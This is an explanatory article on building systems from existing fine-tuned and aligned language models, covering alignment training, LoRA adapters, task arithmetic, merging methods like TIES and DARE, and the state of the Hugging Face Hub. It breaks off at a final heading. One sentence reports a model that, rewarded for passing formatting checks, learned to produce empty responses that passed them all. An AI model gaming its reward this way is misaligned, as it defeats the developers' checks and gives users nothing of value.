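# Reusing and combining task-specialised, aligned language models for new tasks

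## Fine-tuned and aligned models as reusable parts

Model reuse means building a system for a new task out of models already trained for other tasks. A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Several companies publish the weights of their large models, so anyone can train one further and publish the result. The Hugging Face Hub, a public website for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of add-on modules that users made this way for their own problems. Researchers want to know how far these modules can help people with different problems.

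### From raw text to an aligned model

Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, they run trillions of tokens of text through the network and adjust its weights to make each actual next token more probable. They don't need to label the text, because the next token is the right answer. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. The starting model is called the base model, and a model fine-tuned for one task or domain, such as contract law or Python, is called a specialist. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on prompts paired with good responses. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, describes the usual procedure. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but only the response tokens count towards the training objective,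 so it learns to write answers rather than prompts. A base model can already be instruction-tuned. For example, much public fine-tuning starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct.

Example responses show what a good answer looks like, but they carry no information about which of two passable answers people prefer. Alignment training supplies that. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first collects comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. On these the developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score. Cohere uses the Bradley–Terry form, in which the probability that people prefer response a to response b is σ(R(a) − R(b)), where R is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses,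 the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model's weights to maximise

E[ R(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the model in training and π_ref a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL term measures how far π's output probabilities have drifted from π_ref's, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The penalty matters because a score only approximates quality. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, rewarded a model for passing automatic checks on its formatting, and it soon produced minimal, empty responses that passed every check.

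Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. The developer trains the model directly on the comparisons by ordinary supervised learning, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, again with a frozen copy as the reference.

An aligned model is one that its developer has trained to follow instructions and stated preferences, including refusing harmful requests. Cohere's team balanced refusal examples with harmless prompts of similar vocabulary and structure, because a model trained on too many refusals refuses too often. The aligned behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, and later training for another purpose can shift it.

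### Adapters and task vectors

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and the result is a file as large as the base model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the most widely used way around this. In the notation of Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, with W′ for the adapted matrix, it is

W′ = W + sBA

W is one of the base model's weight matrices, with n rows and m columns, and stays frozen. Training changes only B, which is n by r, and A, which is r by m, where the rank r is small. The scaling factor s is fixed. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, but A and B contain far fewer numbers. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original. However, BA can have a rank of at most 16, so the adapter can change W along at most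 16 independent directions out of 4,096.

After training, the user can add sBA to W and run the result like any other model, or store the small matrices separately and load them on demand. Either way, the adapter is a set of corrections to its base model's weights, and there is no reason to expect the same corrections to help a model with different weights.

The same idea of a correction applies to full fine-tuning. The task vector of a fine-tuned model is its weights minus the weights of its base. If a weight is 0.50 in the base and 0.53 in the specialist, that entry of the task vector is 0.03. For an adapter, the task vector is sBA in every matrix that the adapter changes and zero elsewhere. A developer with task vectors τ₁, …, τₖ from one base θ can build a new model as θ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₖτₖ, where each merging coefficient λ scales its task vector. Adding the vectors does not always combine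 the skills. When it does, the main reason, according to the survey by Song and Zheng (2026), *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, is that models fine-tuned from one base stay close together in weight space, and the points between them tend to be good models too.

### The reuse problem

Suppose a clinic wants a model that answers patients' questions about their bills in Portuguese, and nobody has made one. There is a medical model, a Portuguese chat model and a customer-service model, all fine-tuned from the same base model. These three are the clinic's pool, and answering the billing questions is its target task. The clinic has forty old conversations it may use, but it can't find out what the three models were trained on.

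Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) formalise the problem for aligned models in *Collab*. Developers have aligned each model in a pool, π₁, …, πₖ, to its own reward function, r₁, …, rₖ. The user wants responses that maximise a target reward function for the new task. The functions r₁, …, rₖ are hidden because they are proprietary or exist only implicitly in training data that outsiders cannot see.

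The missing data makes it harder to select a model, which is the first step in reuse. *A Unifying Perspective on Model Reuse* (Zhou and Ye, 2025) describes reuse from a collection as selecting a model and then adapting it. To select one, the user needs some measure of how close each candidate is to the target task. A well-known measure, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive a model is to changes in each weight, but computing it properly requires examples from the model's own training set. Liu and colleagues had no such examples for the 958 public adapters they studied, so they used an approximation based on the adapters' weights alone. They also used 100 labelled examples of each target task. A user may have none, and would then have to select a model using only the query.

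Components can be combined in three ways. Merging combines their weights into one model before any query arrives. Routing keeps the adapters separate, chooses which to use for each query or token, and combines their outputs inside the network's layers. The third way keeps whole models intact and generates each token by either switching between the models or pooling their next-token probabilities.

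### Saved compute and unavailable data

RLHF on a large model updates billions of weights, and a developer who starts again for each new requirement has to repeat that training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) developed an alternative for adding mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one expert per domain, put the experts side by side in each layer, and trained a small router to choose between them. If domains arrive one at a time and each needs the same amount of training, a developer who retrains on everything at each addition trains on one domain, then two, then three, which comes to n(n+1)/2 units of training after n additions, compared with n units for training only the new expert each time. With four domains, that is ten units against four, plus the training of the router, for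 which 5% of the fine-tuning data was enough.

The combined model averaged 49.1 over seven categories of tests. Retraining one model on all the new data gave 47.8, or 50.5 when the team also re-ran mid-training, a stage of continued pretraining on large domain corpora. Training the parts separately therefore lowered the average score little or not at all. But the combined model did worse on the chat tests, scoring 38.7, compared with 48.9 for the original model and 43.9 and 43.2 for the two retrained models. The combined model is also larger, since each of its layers has five feed-forward blocks, while each layer of a retrained model has one.

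Sometimes a team can afford the compute to train a model but cannot get the data. A hospital that cannot share its notes can perhaps share a model trained on them, and outsiders then have no other way to use what the notes contain. An experiment by Tsymboi and colleagues at the Russian company T-Tech gives some idea of how much private data can help. They trained one version of a model partly on logs of their company's own requests and another without them. On a benchmark drawn from those requests, the first scored 69.6 and the second 66.8, while their scores on other benchmarks were close. T-Tech published only the second. Companies that keep their data private may well do the same with models trained on it, which limits how much of this knowledge reaches a public pool.

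### Command A and the division of labour

Cohere built Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters, by merging specialised models, partly so that its teams could work on different abilities at the same time. Code and safety, for example, need different data and algorithms, because unit tests can check a program automatically, whereas safety depends on human judgement. From a single instruction-tuned model, the company trained six experts, covering code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, retrieval-augmented generation (answering from documents that a search system supplies), and general and long-document tasks. It merged the six, trained six more experts from the merged model using reinforcement learning and preference training, and then merged those as well.

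*Command A* describes merging expert models with a weighted average, using coefficients that the team searched for by hand. More elaborate methods brought no significant improvement. The paper reports that the merged model scored 1.8% below the experts on average, with the largest drop in code. The team could change the balance between abilities by recomputing the average, without further training. Evaluation took more work, because the team had to measure about 500 metrics for every candidate.

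The 1.8% loss is not a good guide to merging off-the-shelf models, because people who download models can't control how they were trained. Cohere built its experts to fit together. They shared a starting point, each was trained on a little data from the other domains, and the team watched for small inconsistencies in style and formatting, which were enough to make experts interfere with each other. The team put much of its effort into changing how the experts were trained so that they would merge well, and it concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than any one expert's peak performance.

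### One model to run, and alignment to keep

Companies that run models on their own hardware have another reason to merge them. At T-Tech, more than 200 internal applications share a limited number of processors. Each team used to choose its own model, new generations arrived every quarter, and nobody could retire the old ones. Song and Zheng point out that a merged model costs no more to run than any one of its components, so Tsymboi and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, trained three experts from it (for general requests, following exact instructions and calling software functions) and merged them. The merged model now handles 116 million requests a month, half of the platform's traffic. It costs 2.8 to 3.9 times less per token than a model with about seven times as many parameters, and scores higher on the company's own benchmark (69.6 versus 65.8).

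They also tried training one model for all three purposes at once. In ordinary fine-tuning, this worked about as well as separate training, so they did not use experts at that stage. In reinforcement learning, the three rewards interfered with each other. The jointly trained model scored 60.9 on calling functions in Russian, against 66.0 for the merged model, and joint training matched the merged model only with a better starting point and 1.7 times the budget.

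Developers who add a skill to an aligned model also want to keep its alignment rather than repeat the human work and computing that produced it. Cohere, for example, specially trained its own annotators and outside vendors to label safety data, some of it potentially distressing. Morrison and colleagues tried to protect the original model's abilities by keeping a frozen copy of its feed-forward blocks beside the new experts, but the chat score still fell. Safety did behave like a separate part in their system. When they added the safety expert last, the average on safety tests rose from 74.9 to 94.0, and no other category moved by more than two points.

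Cohere found that merging does not guarantee alignment with what people want, even though its merged model contained a safety expert and had been through preference training. The team therefore added a final phase of fine-tuning, preference training and RLHF, which affected how safely and helpfully the model responds more than anything else they did. In comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o on general prompts, human judges preferred an earlier merged version 43.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and the final model 50.4% of the time. On code, the figure rose from 30.0% to 46.8%.

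### The case against reuse

Training a new adapter takes little data. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct on 62 tasks, where it averaged 46.7% with a prompt alone. They then trained a target-task adapter for each task, from scratch, on examples of that task. With a hundred examples per task (80 for training and 20 for validation), the average rose to 65.7%, and merging in public adapters added little to that. Anyone who can gather a hundred examples can therefore train an adapter instead of relying on a pool of existing ones and guessing what data they were trained on. The case for doing so is weaker when examples are unavailable, and probably also when the desired behaviour is hard to convey in so few. For example, Cohere needed a dedicated expert and a further phase of training after the merge to get a model to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

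General models also keep improving, and each improvement can remove a reason for having a specialist. In August 2025, for example, Cohere (2025) announced a separate reasoning model, Command A Reasoning. Its successor, Command A+, which Cohere (2026) released the following May, has 218 billion parameters. Cohere presents it as a single model for image input, reasoning, translation and agentic tasks, which take several steps and use software tools. At T-Tech, a few teams tried the merged model but went back to their old ones because they needed stronger agentic abilities than a model of its size could offer. On a Russian test of long conversations, the merged model scored 34.1, while the model seven times larger scored 46.2.

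New generations of base models also complicate reuse, because an adapter made for last year's base does not fit this year's. Tsymboi and colleagues report that their model takes few enough resources to update every production cycle, about once a month. Moving it to a new base would still mean retraining its three experts, unless their skills can be transferred.

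## Public collections of fine-tuned and aligned models

The Hugging Face Hub is the largest public collection of machine-learning models, so it is the obvious place to look for a component. It held more than 3 million models in September 2026, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Between January and July that year, the number rose from 2.43 to 2.96 million, or about 2,500 a day, according to an August report by Hugging Face cited by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026) in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

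Most of these are of no use as components for a language task. Many don't handle text. For example, the most downloaded model on the Hub in a 2025 snapshot detected explicit images. Others are quantised copies, which store a model's weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware, but add no new skill. Few of the rest have many users. According to the August report, 85.6% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, while about 44,000 models (1.5%) account for 99.2% of all downloads.

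The 85.6% figure is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half of the 2 million models then on the Hub had fewer than 200 downloads. Lifetime downloads can only rise, so that share could not have passed about two-thirds, even if no model added since had been downloaded. The company probably changed how it counts. Both reports show that use is very concentrated. In the March report, the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads.

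Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, which runs the Hub, for $12.93 billion, but the purchase had not closed as of 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports a target of the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval. Nvidia's Jensen Huang promises that the Hub will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. If a future owner restricted access, everyone who takes components from the Hub would have fewer to choose from.

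### Which base models people build on

A derivative is any model made from another by fine-tuning it, training an adapter for it, merging it or quantising it. Alibaba's Qwen models have the most. Constellation Research, quoting the August report, gives 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models. Qwen's total is 2.6 times Meta's (implying about 58,000) and 4.7 times that of Meta's Llama models alone (implying about 32,000). Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day, a rate that would have taken it past 170,000 around the start of November. Hugging Face's next report gives the figure as 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

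In March, Hugging Face counted about 113,000 Qwen derivatives and more than 200,000 models with Qwen in their tags. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, as Fortune (2026) reported. A looser definition of "derivative" could explain much of the difference.

Going by those tags, about 70% of Qwen's derivatives are adapters, 21% are full fine-tunes and 7% are quantised copies. Among derivatives of Google's models, 52% are adapters and 43% are full fine-tunes. The counts include no merges, although the Hub hosts many, so merges are probably listed under another heading.

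For reuse, the number of derivatives of a single base model matters more than the size of the Hub. "Qwen" refers to hundreds of models of different sizes and generations, and an adapter for one does not fit the others. The 151,448 derivatives therefore fall into many separate groups, most of them far smaller.

### Family trees

A model family is a base model together with every model derived from it, directly or through other derivatives. It can be drawn as a family tree, with an arrow from each parent to each child. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 derivatives at the time. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies came directly from the base model. Of these eighteen, only two fine-tunes had derivatives of their own, but the tree ran to five generations. A merge has several parents, so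 a family that contains merges is not strictly a tree.

A family tree shows which models share a base and are therefore candidates for merging, but some of these relationships are easy to miss. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other developers' models, is the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may name Unsloth as the parent. A user who looks only at the models listed under Qwen could then miss the fine-tuned model, even though its weights descend from Qwen's.

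Laufer and colleagues wanted to know how much the members of a family have in common. They collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on the Hub. Each record is a short structured list with the model's task, licence, languages and parent. They turned each one into a list of numbers, one per term, in which a term counts for more if it is frequent in that record and rare in the others. The similarity of two models a and b is then the cosine of the angle between their lists:

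similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score is 1 if two records use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share no terms. The analysis covered model families linked by fine-tuning and excluded merges, adapters and quantised copies.

Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs of models, and the similarity decreased with distance in the family tree. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. This would make sense if fine-tuners tend to make the same changes rather than random ones, and the team found three such trends. Licences change from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones (which allow almost any use) or copyleft ones (which require derivatives to carry the same terms). Models go from supporting many languages to supporting only English. Model cards, in which developers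 describe their models, get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

These findings cover only the models' labels, because the team did not compare weights or test scores. A changed label may not reflect a change in the model. For example, a developer might fine-tune a multilingual model on English data and tag it as English. The model may still write good Portuguese, but the clinic from the previous section, which needs answers in Portuguese, would never see it in a search filtered by language.

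### The Model Atlas

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, propose a Model Atlas that would record every model's parents, its training data, how its developer changed it and how well it performs. Users could then search by what a model can do, and the owner of a dataset could trace which models descend from it. If a model had a known bias, users could check its descendants for the same bias.

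The first version of Horwitz and colleagues' map covers only about 63,000 of more than 1.5 million models, because fewer than 30% of models on the Hub name a parent. Among the models covered, merging is about 35 times more common for language models than for vision models, and merged language models are frequently more popular than their parents. Horwitz and colleagues also measured a model's influence by how often people download its descendants. Merged models had on average 30% more influence than siblings that were not merged.

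They caution that this does not show that merging is the cause. People who merge models presumably pick parent models that already look good, which would give the result an advantage regardless of what merging contributes. Popularity is also a weak measure of quality.

The team also used the map to estimate how good untested models are. Only 300 of the 17,500 models in the Mistral-7B family had a score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For each of the others, the team averaged the scores of its nearest relatives in the tree, and they report that this predicted accuracy surprisingly well. This could save a user from testing hundreds of mediocre models. However, users most want to find models that are much better than their relatives, and an average will tend to miss these.

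### Smaller collections with better records

AdapterHub, a public collection of adapters, launched in 2020, before most of today's chat models existed. It was mainly for BERT and similar models, which people used to classify text or find answers in it. Its adapters were mostly small extra layers inserted into the network rather than the low-rank matrices of LoRA. They established the idea that people could share a skill as a small file and load it into a common base model, but the files do not fit a Llama or Qwen model.

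Researchers who compare ways of reusing adapters often train their own pool instead of using a public collection. They train one adapter per task, all from the same base model. A common source of tasks is Flan, a public collection of datasets that Google rewrote as instructions. Two such pools, one of 48 Flan tasks and one of 256, have been used to test methods that pick adapters automatically. The comparison between methods is fair because the researchers know exactly what each adapter learned, and no adapter is broken or mislabelled. But a method that does well with these adapters may do worse with ones trained by other people, such as the 958 public adapters that Liu and colleagues collected.

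The best-documented families of aligned models come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Ai2 publishes the final versions of its Tülu and OLMo models along with versions from the separate stages of training. A researcher can subtract the weights after instruction tuning from the weights after preference training to get a task vector for preference training alone. Developers of most public models release only the final version, so outsiders can't separate the stages. Ai2 also publishes its training data (Ai2, 2026). These releases take up a lot of space, and in August 2026 Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's storage on the Hub, to nearly two petabytes.

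Reward models are also available for reuse. Ai2's RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores a better response to a prompt higher than a worse one. Users can also treat its public ranking as a catalogue and choose a reward model from it to supply the target reward for a new task. However, a highly ranked model may still judge that task poorly, particularly if the task is as specialised as medical billing.

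### Finding a component

On the Hub, the clinic would start from its base model's page and list the models that name the base model as their parent. It could then narrow the list by language or task, sort it by downloads, read the model cards of the first few and try those models on its forty old conversations, though each of these steps can go wrong.

Search depends mostly on what developers wrote about their models. Horwitz and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs that has a peacock category. Tens of thousands of models on the Hub were trained on ImageNet and so can presumably recognise a peacock, but a search for "peacock" returned fewer than 100 results. A medical chat model that is good at explaining bills would be just as hard to find if its card didn't mention billing.

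Automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same model also inflate download counts, as Hugging Face acknowledges. Interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so its lifetime total partly reflects how much attention the launch received. Sorting by downloads also reinforces the existing ranking, because people download the models they find at the top.

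Kahana and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested a large number of fine-tuned models and found some that are rarely downloaded but clearly outperform the popular versions of the same base model, for example in mathematics. Popularity is therefore not a reliable substitute for testing, but fully testing every model takes a lot of compute. They propose testing in rounds, giving every candidate a few questions and dropping the weakest before asking more.

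Suppose there are 1,000 candidate models and a full test has 1,000 questions. Testing every model in full would take a million answers. If every model first gets 20 questions, the best 100 then get 100 more, and the best ten get the full 1,000, the total is 20,000 + 10,000 + 10,000, or 40,000 answers. There is some risk of eliminating a good model because it happens to do badly on its first 20 questions.

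The clinic has only forty conversations, too few to run even the second of these rounds. A model that would answer 70% of patients' questions well could easily score anywhere between 55% and 85% on a sample of forty. With hundreds of candidates, part of the top score will be due to chance. A user with so few examples should start from a short list, which means relying again on descriptions and download counts.

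### Missing records and unclear licences

The share of models with no description is uncertain. Laufer and colleagues found no model card for 33% of the models in their snapshot, while Horwitz and colleagues say in one place that over half of models lack a card and in another that over 60% do. The teams may have counted differently. In Laufer and colleagues' study, a card could be as short as 11 characters, and the median was 238 words. Even a model with a card may lack the details that matter here, as fewer than 15% of models on the Hub report any accuracy figure.

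Failing to identify a model's base hinders reuse the most, because users need the base model's weights to compute a task vector. The omission affects adapters even more, since an adapter cannot run without its base. The shapes of an adapter's matrices narrow down the possible bases but may not identify the right one. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version have weight matrices of the same shapes, so an adapter trained for one will load into the other without an error message, even though its corrections were computed for different weights. An adapter may be unusable even when its base is named. In an audit of 80 sampled adapters, only 7.5% passed basic checks.

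When a specialist model's training data is undisclosed, users cannot easily tell whether it scored well on a public test because its developer trained it on that test's questions. They also cannot tell whether two specialists learned from much the same data, in which case combining them may add little. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that the share of downloads going to models whose developers disclose available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

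Licences matter most to anyone who wants to publish or sell what they build. Horwitz and colleagues found licence details for only 8% of models. Laufer and colleagues found that over 60% of stated licences are permissive, most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. But some of those labels conflict with the terms of the parent model. Apache 2.0 tends to appear on models descended from those under Meta's Llama 3 licence, which carries conditions that Apache 2.0 lacks. A fine-tuner who relabels a Llama derivative probably cannot release the next user from Meta's terms.

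Anyone who publishes a merge of five models has to satisfy all five licences, along with those of the models they descend from. If one of the five has no licence, the publisher has no clear permission to distribute the result, and can remove that model only by merging again without it. The problem is easier to fix when adapters are kept as separate files, because the user can delete the one without a licence.

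## Merging the weights of several models into one

Merging produces a single file that runs like any other model. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) report in *MERGE³* that merged models make up around 30% of the entries on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open language models. Merging takes little compute and requires none of the components' training data. But the components may need different values for the same weight, and the merged model can have only one.

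### Why a shared base is necessary

Averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch usually produces a network that works much worse than either. One reason is that the order of a network's hidden units (the values it computes between input and output) is arbitrary. Suppose unit 1 responds to numbers and unit 2 to Portuguese in one network, and the reverse is true in the other. Both networks work equally well, but in their average each unit responds partly to numbers and partly to Portuguese, and the later layers can't separate the two. A layer of n units has n! orderings that compute the same function, so two separate training runs have practically no chance of arriving at the same one. Song and Zheng explain that models fine-tuned from the same base keep the order set during pretraining.

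To find out whether two models can be averaged, researchers measure the loss, a number that rises as a model's predictions get worse, along the straight line between them. Each point on the line is a model with weights (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, where α runs from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is

barrier = max over α of L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − max(L(θ₁), L(θ₂))

If the barrier is close to zero, no model on the line is noticeably worse than the worse of the two ends. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity, and models fine-tuned from one base usually have it. Distance matters too. For trained models, Song and Zheng give the bound

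L(average) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)) ≤ (M/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where M limits how sharply the loss can curve and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the models. If the models are twice as far apart, averaging them can do up to four times the damage. Fine-tuning typically moves the weights only a little, which keeps the bound low.

However, both formulas use a single loss, while the specialists have different tasks. The clinic's Portuguese chat model may have a high loss on medical questions, so a merge could satisfy both formulas and still be much worse at medicine than the medical model. A shared base makes the merged model likely to function, but it may still lose the specialists' skills.

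Some algorithms reorder one network's units to match another's before averaging their weights. According to Song and Zheng, the matched units can still produce values in different ranges, so the average needs further correction. People who merge public language models avoid the problem by using only models derived from the same base model.

### Averaging and task arithmetic

Because the components share a base θ₀, averaging their weights is the same as adding the average of their task vectors to the base:

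θ = θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n

Task arithmetic replaces 1/n with a coefficient λ that the user chooses, either a single value for all the components or a separate value for each. Setting λ = 1 adds every task vector at full strength, which people often call naive merging. A negative coefficient subtracts a task vector to try to remove a behaviour.

Suppose the clinic's base model has only three weights. The medical model's task vector is (0.6, −0.4, 0.05) and the Portuguese model's is (0.2, 0.5, −0.03). Averaging gives (0.4, 0.05, 0.01). Fine-tuning raised the first weight in both models, so the average raises it too. Fine-tuning moved the second weight far in opposite directions, so the average loses almost all of both changes. Naive merging gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.02), which still loses most of the changes to the second weight and also moves the first weight further than either model did.

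There is a reason to expect addition to combine skills. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis, interprets a task vector as an approximate gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. The simplest case is a single step of gradient descent with step size η. Each specialist's task vector is then −η∇L(θ₀) for its own loss, and the sum of two of them is

τ₁ + τ₂ = −η∇L₁(θ₀) − η∇L₂(θ₀) = −η∇(L₁ + L₂)(θ₀)

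The right-hand side is the step that joint training on both tasks would take. After the first step, each specialist computes its gradient at its own weights instead of a jointly trained model's, so the equality becomes an approximation. This approximation probably gets worse as specialists train for longer. A model's skill at its own task is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will merge, and Crisostomi treats proficiency and mergeability as separate properties.

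### TIES and DARE

TIES was designed for conflicts like the one over the second weight. It has three steps:

1. In each task vector, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Keeping two of the three leaves (0.6, −0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0.5, 0).
2. Choose a sign for each weight by adding the remaining entries. The totals are 0.8 and 0.1, so both signs are positive.
3. Average only the entries that have the chosen sign. For the first weight, that is the average of 0.6 and 0.2. For the second, only 0.5 qualifies.

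The result is (0.4, 0.5, 0). TIES keeps the Portuguese model's full change to the second weight, so the merged value is 0.9 away from the medical model's −0.4, compared with 0.45 for the average. TIES also discards both small changes to the third weight. These may be noise, but a real model has billions of small changes, and together they could matter.

Implementations differ in the last step. The formula in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) divides by the total number of models, including those overruled in step 2, which would make the second entry 0.25.

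DARE reduces overlap between task vectors by randomly deleting each entry with probability p. It divides the surviving entries by 1 − p, which leaves each entry's expected value unchanged. With p = 0.5, one draw might turn the medical vector into (1.2, 0, 0.1) and the Portuguese vector into (0, 1, 0), which average to (0.6, 0.5, 0.05). Another might produce (0, −0.8, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0), which average to (0.2, −0.4, 0). The second weight keeps only the Portuguese change in the first draw and only the medical change in the second. In a real layer, each output is a sum over thousands of weights, so much of this randomness averages out. The expected result is the same as without DARE, so on average DARE resolves no conflicts.

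### Merging by singular vectors

The methods so far treat a task vector as a long list of separate numbers. But most weights belong to matrices, and singular value decomposition splits the change to a matrix into simple pieces:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern, v, in the layer's input and adds one pattern, u, to the layer's output. The singular value σ is the piece's strength. Crisostomi argues that task vectors inherit from gradients the property that a few strong pieces account for most of the change.

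TSV-Merge splits the change that each of T specialists makes to a weight matrix into pieces and keeps the strongest 1/T of them, so that the pieces from all the specialists fit into one matrix. Pieces from different specialists may still point in similar directions and interfere, so the method replaces all the directions with the closest set of mutually perpendicular ones. If two directions are 60 degrees apart, for example, it turns each 15 degrees away from the other. It then recombines the pieces at their original strengths. This approximately preserves each specialist's main directions but loses the weaker ones.

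Iso-C adds the task vectors and then sets all the singular values of the sum to their mean. Values of 9, 2 and 1 would all become 4. This helps a specialist with a weak influence on the sum, but it also amplifies any noise in the weak directions by the same factor.

In *HR-Merge*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy specialists lose in such merges. They merged six adapters for Llama 3 8B, each trained on a different dataset for judging how two texts relate, such as whether one follows from the other. On average, TIES kept 90.5% of the specialists' accuracy and TSV-Merge kept 92.9%. The loss varied widely between datasets. TIES kept only 69.6% on one that involves deciding whether a passage answers a question, while on another the merged model slightly outscored the specialist.

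In tests with image classifiers, Huang and colleagues also subtracted the merged update from each specialist's task vector to find what the merge had left out. The merged model kept an average of 93.3% of the specialists' accuracy on their own tasks. For each task, adding back the largest 10% of that specialist's missing entries raised the average to 99.1%. But each correction worsened performance on all seven other tasks, by 11.7 points on average. Restoring every skill almost completely therefore required a separate copy of the model for each, which is an argument for keeping components separate when practical.

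### Tuning the coefficients

Cohere's team searched for its coefficients by hand. Adaptive merging automates the search using examples of the target task.

LoraHub, a 2023 method for merging adapters, tunes one coefficient per adapter on a few labelled examples. Its gradient-free optimiser proposes sets of coefficients, scores each resulting model on the examples, and then searches near the best sets. The score also penalises large coefficients to discourage overfitting. With about twenty adapters, there are only about twenty coefficients to tune, so a few examples can be enough. The optimiser also needs no memory for gradients.

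LoraHub averages the two small matrices of the adapters separately, and this is not the same as averaging the adapters' effects. For two adapters with coefficients w₁ and w₂,

(w₁B₁ + w₂B₂)(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂) = w₁²B₁A₁ + w₂²B₂A₂ + w₁w₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last term pairs one adapter's B with the other's A, a combination that nobody trained, but the merged adapter is as small as each original. Adding the full products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ avoids the mixed term but can double the rank.

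AdaMerging tunes its coefficients, one per task vector or one per task vector and layer, by gradient descent on unlabelled inputs from the target tasks. Without labels to compare with, it minimises the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model is confident. A prediction split 50/50 between two answers has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.33. This approach assumes that confident answers tend to be correct, but a merged model can be confidently wrong. The method was developed for image classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and it is less clear what confidence means for a long written answer.

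π-Tuning starts by training an adapter for the target task. It then uses Fisher information to find existing adapters from similar tasks, and tunes the new adapter and the mixing coefficients together, by gradient descent on labelled examples of the target task. It needs more data than LoraHub and has far more numbers to fit. It also needs a target-task adapter to begin with, and in Liu and colleagues' tests merging public adapters into such an adapter added little.

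Evolutionary merging can tune the settings of any merging method, including TIES. The optimiser creates a population of merged models, tests them, and combines and varies the settings of the best. The testing makes this slow. Mencattini and colleagues estimate that an earlier search with 1,000 trials would have taken well over a month on one consumer graphics card. Their version reduces the computation needed for testing about fiftyfold by using a small part of the test set, as little as 2% in one experiment, and predicting the remaining answers.

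The predictions come from item response theory, a statistical model of exams. The probability that model m answers question i correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·γₘ + βᵢ))

where γₘ lists the model's abilities, αᵢ the abilities that the question requires and βᵢ its difficulty. Mencattini and colleagues assume that the merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its components' abilities. They can then estimate the weights from the few questions that the merged model has answered, and fill in a probability for every other question. The assumption fails when components interfere, as the team acknowledges, although its estimates were still more accurate than those of standard methods.

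The saving is of limited use to someone with little data. Every component must first answer the whole test set so that its abilities can be estimated, and estimating the questions' difficulty requires many other models' published answers to them. This is possible with a standard benchmark but not with the clinic's forty conversations, which no other model has answered.

### Merging models aligned to different preferences

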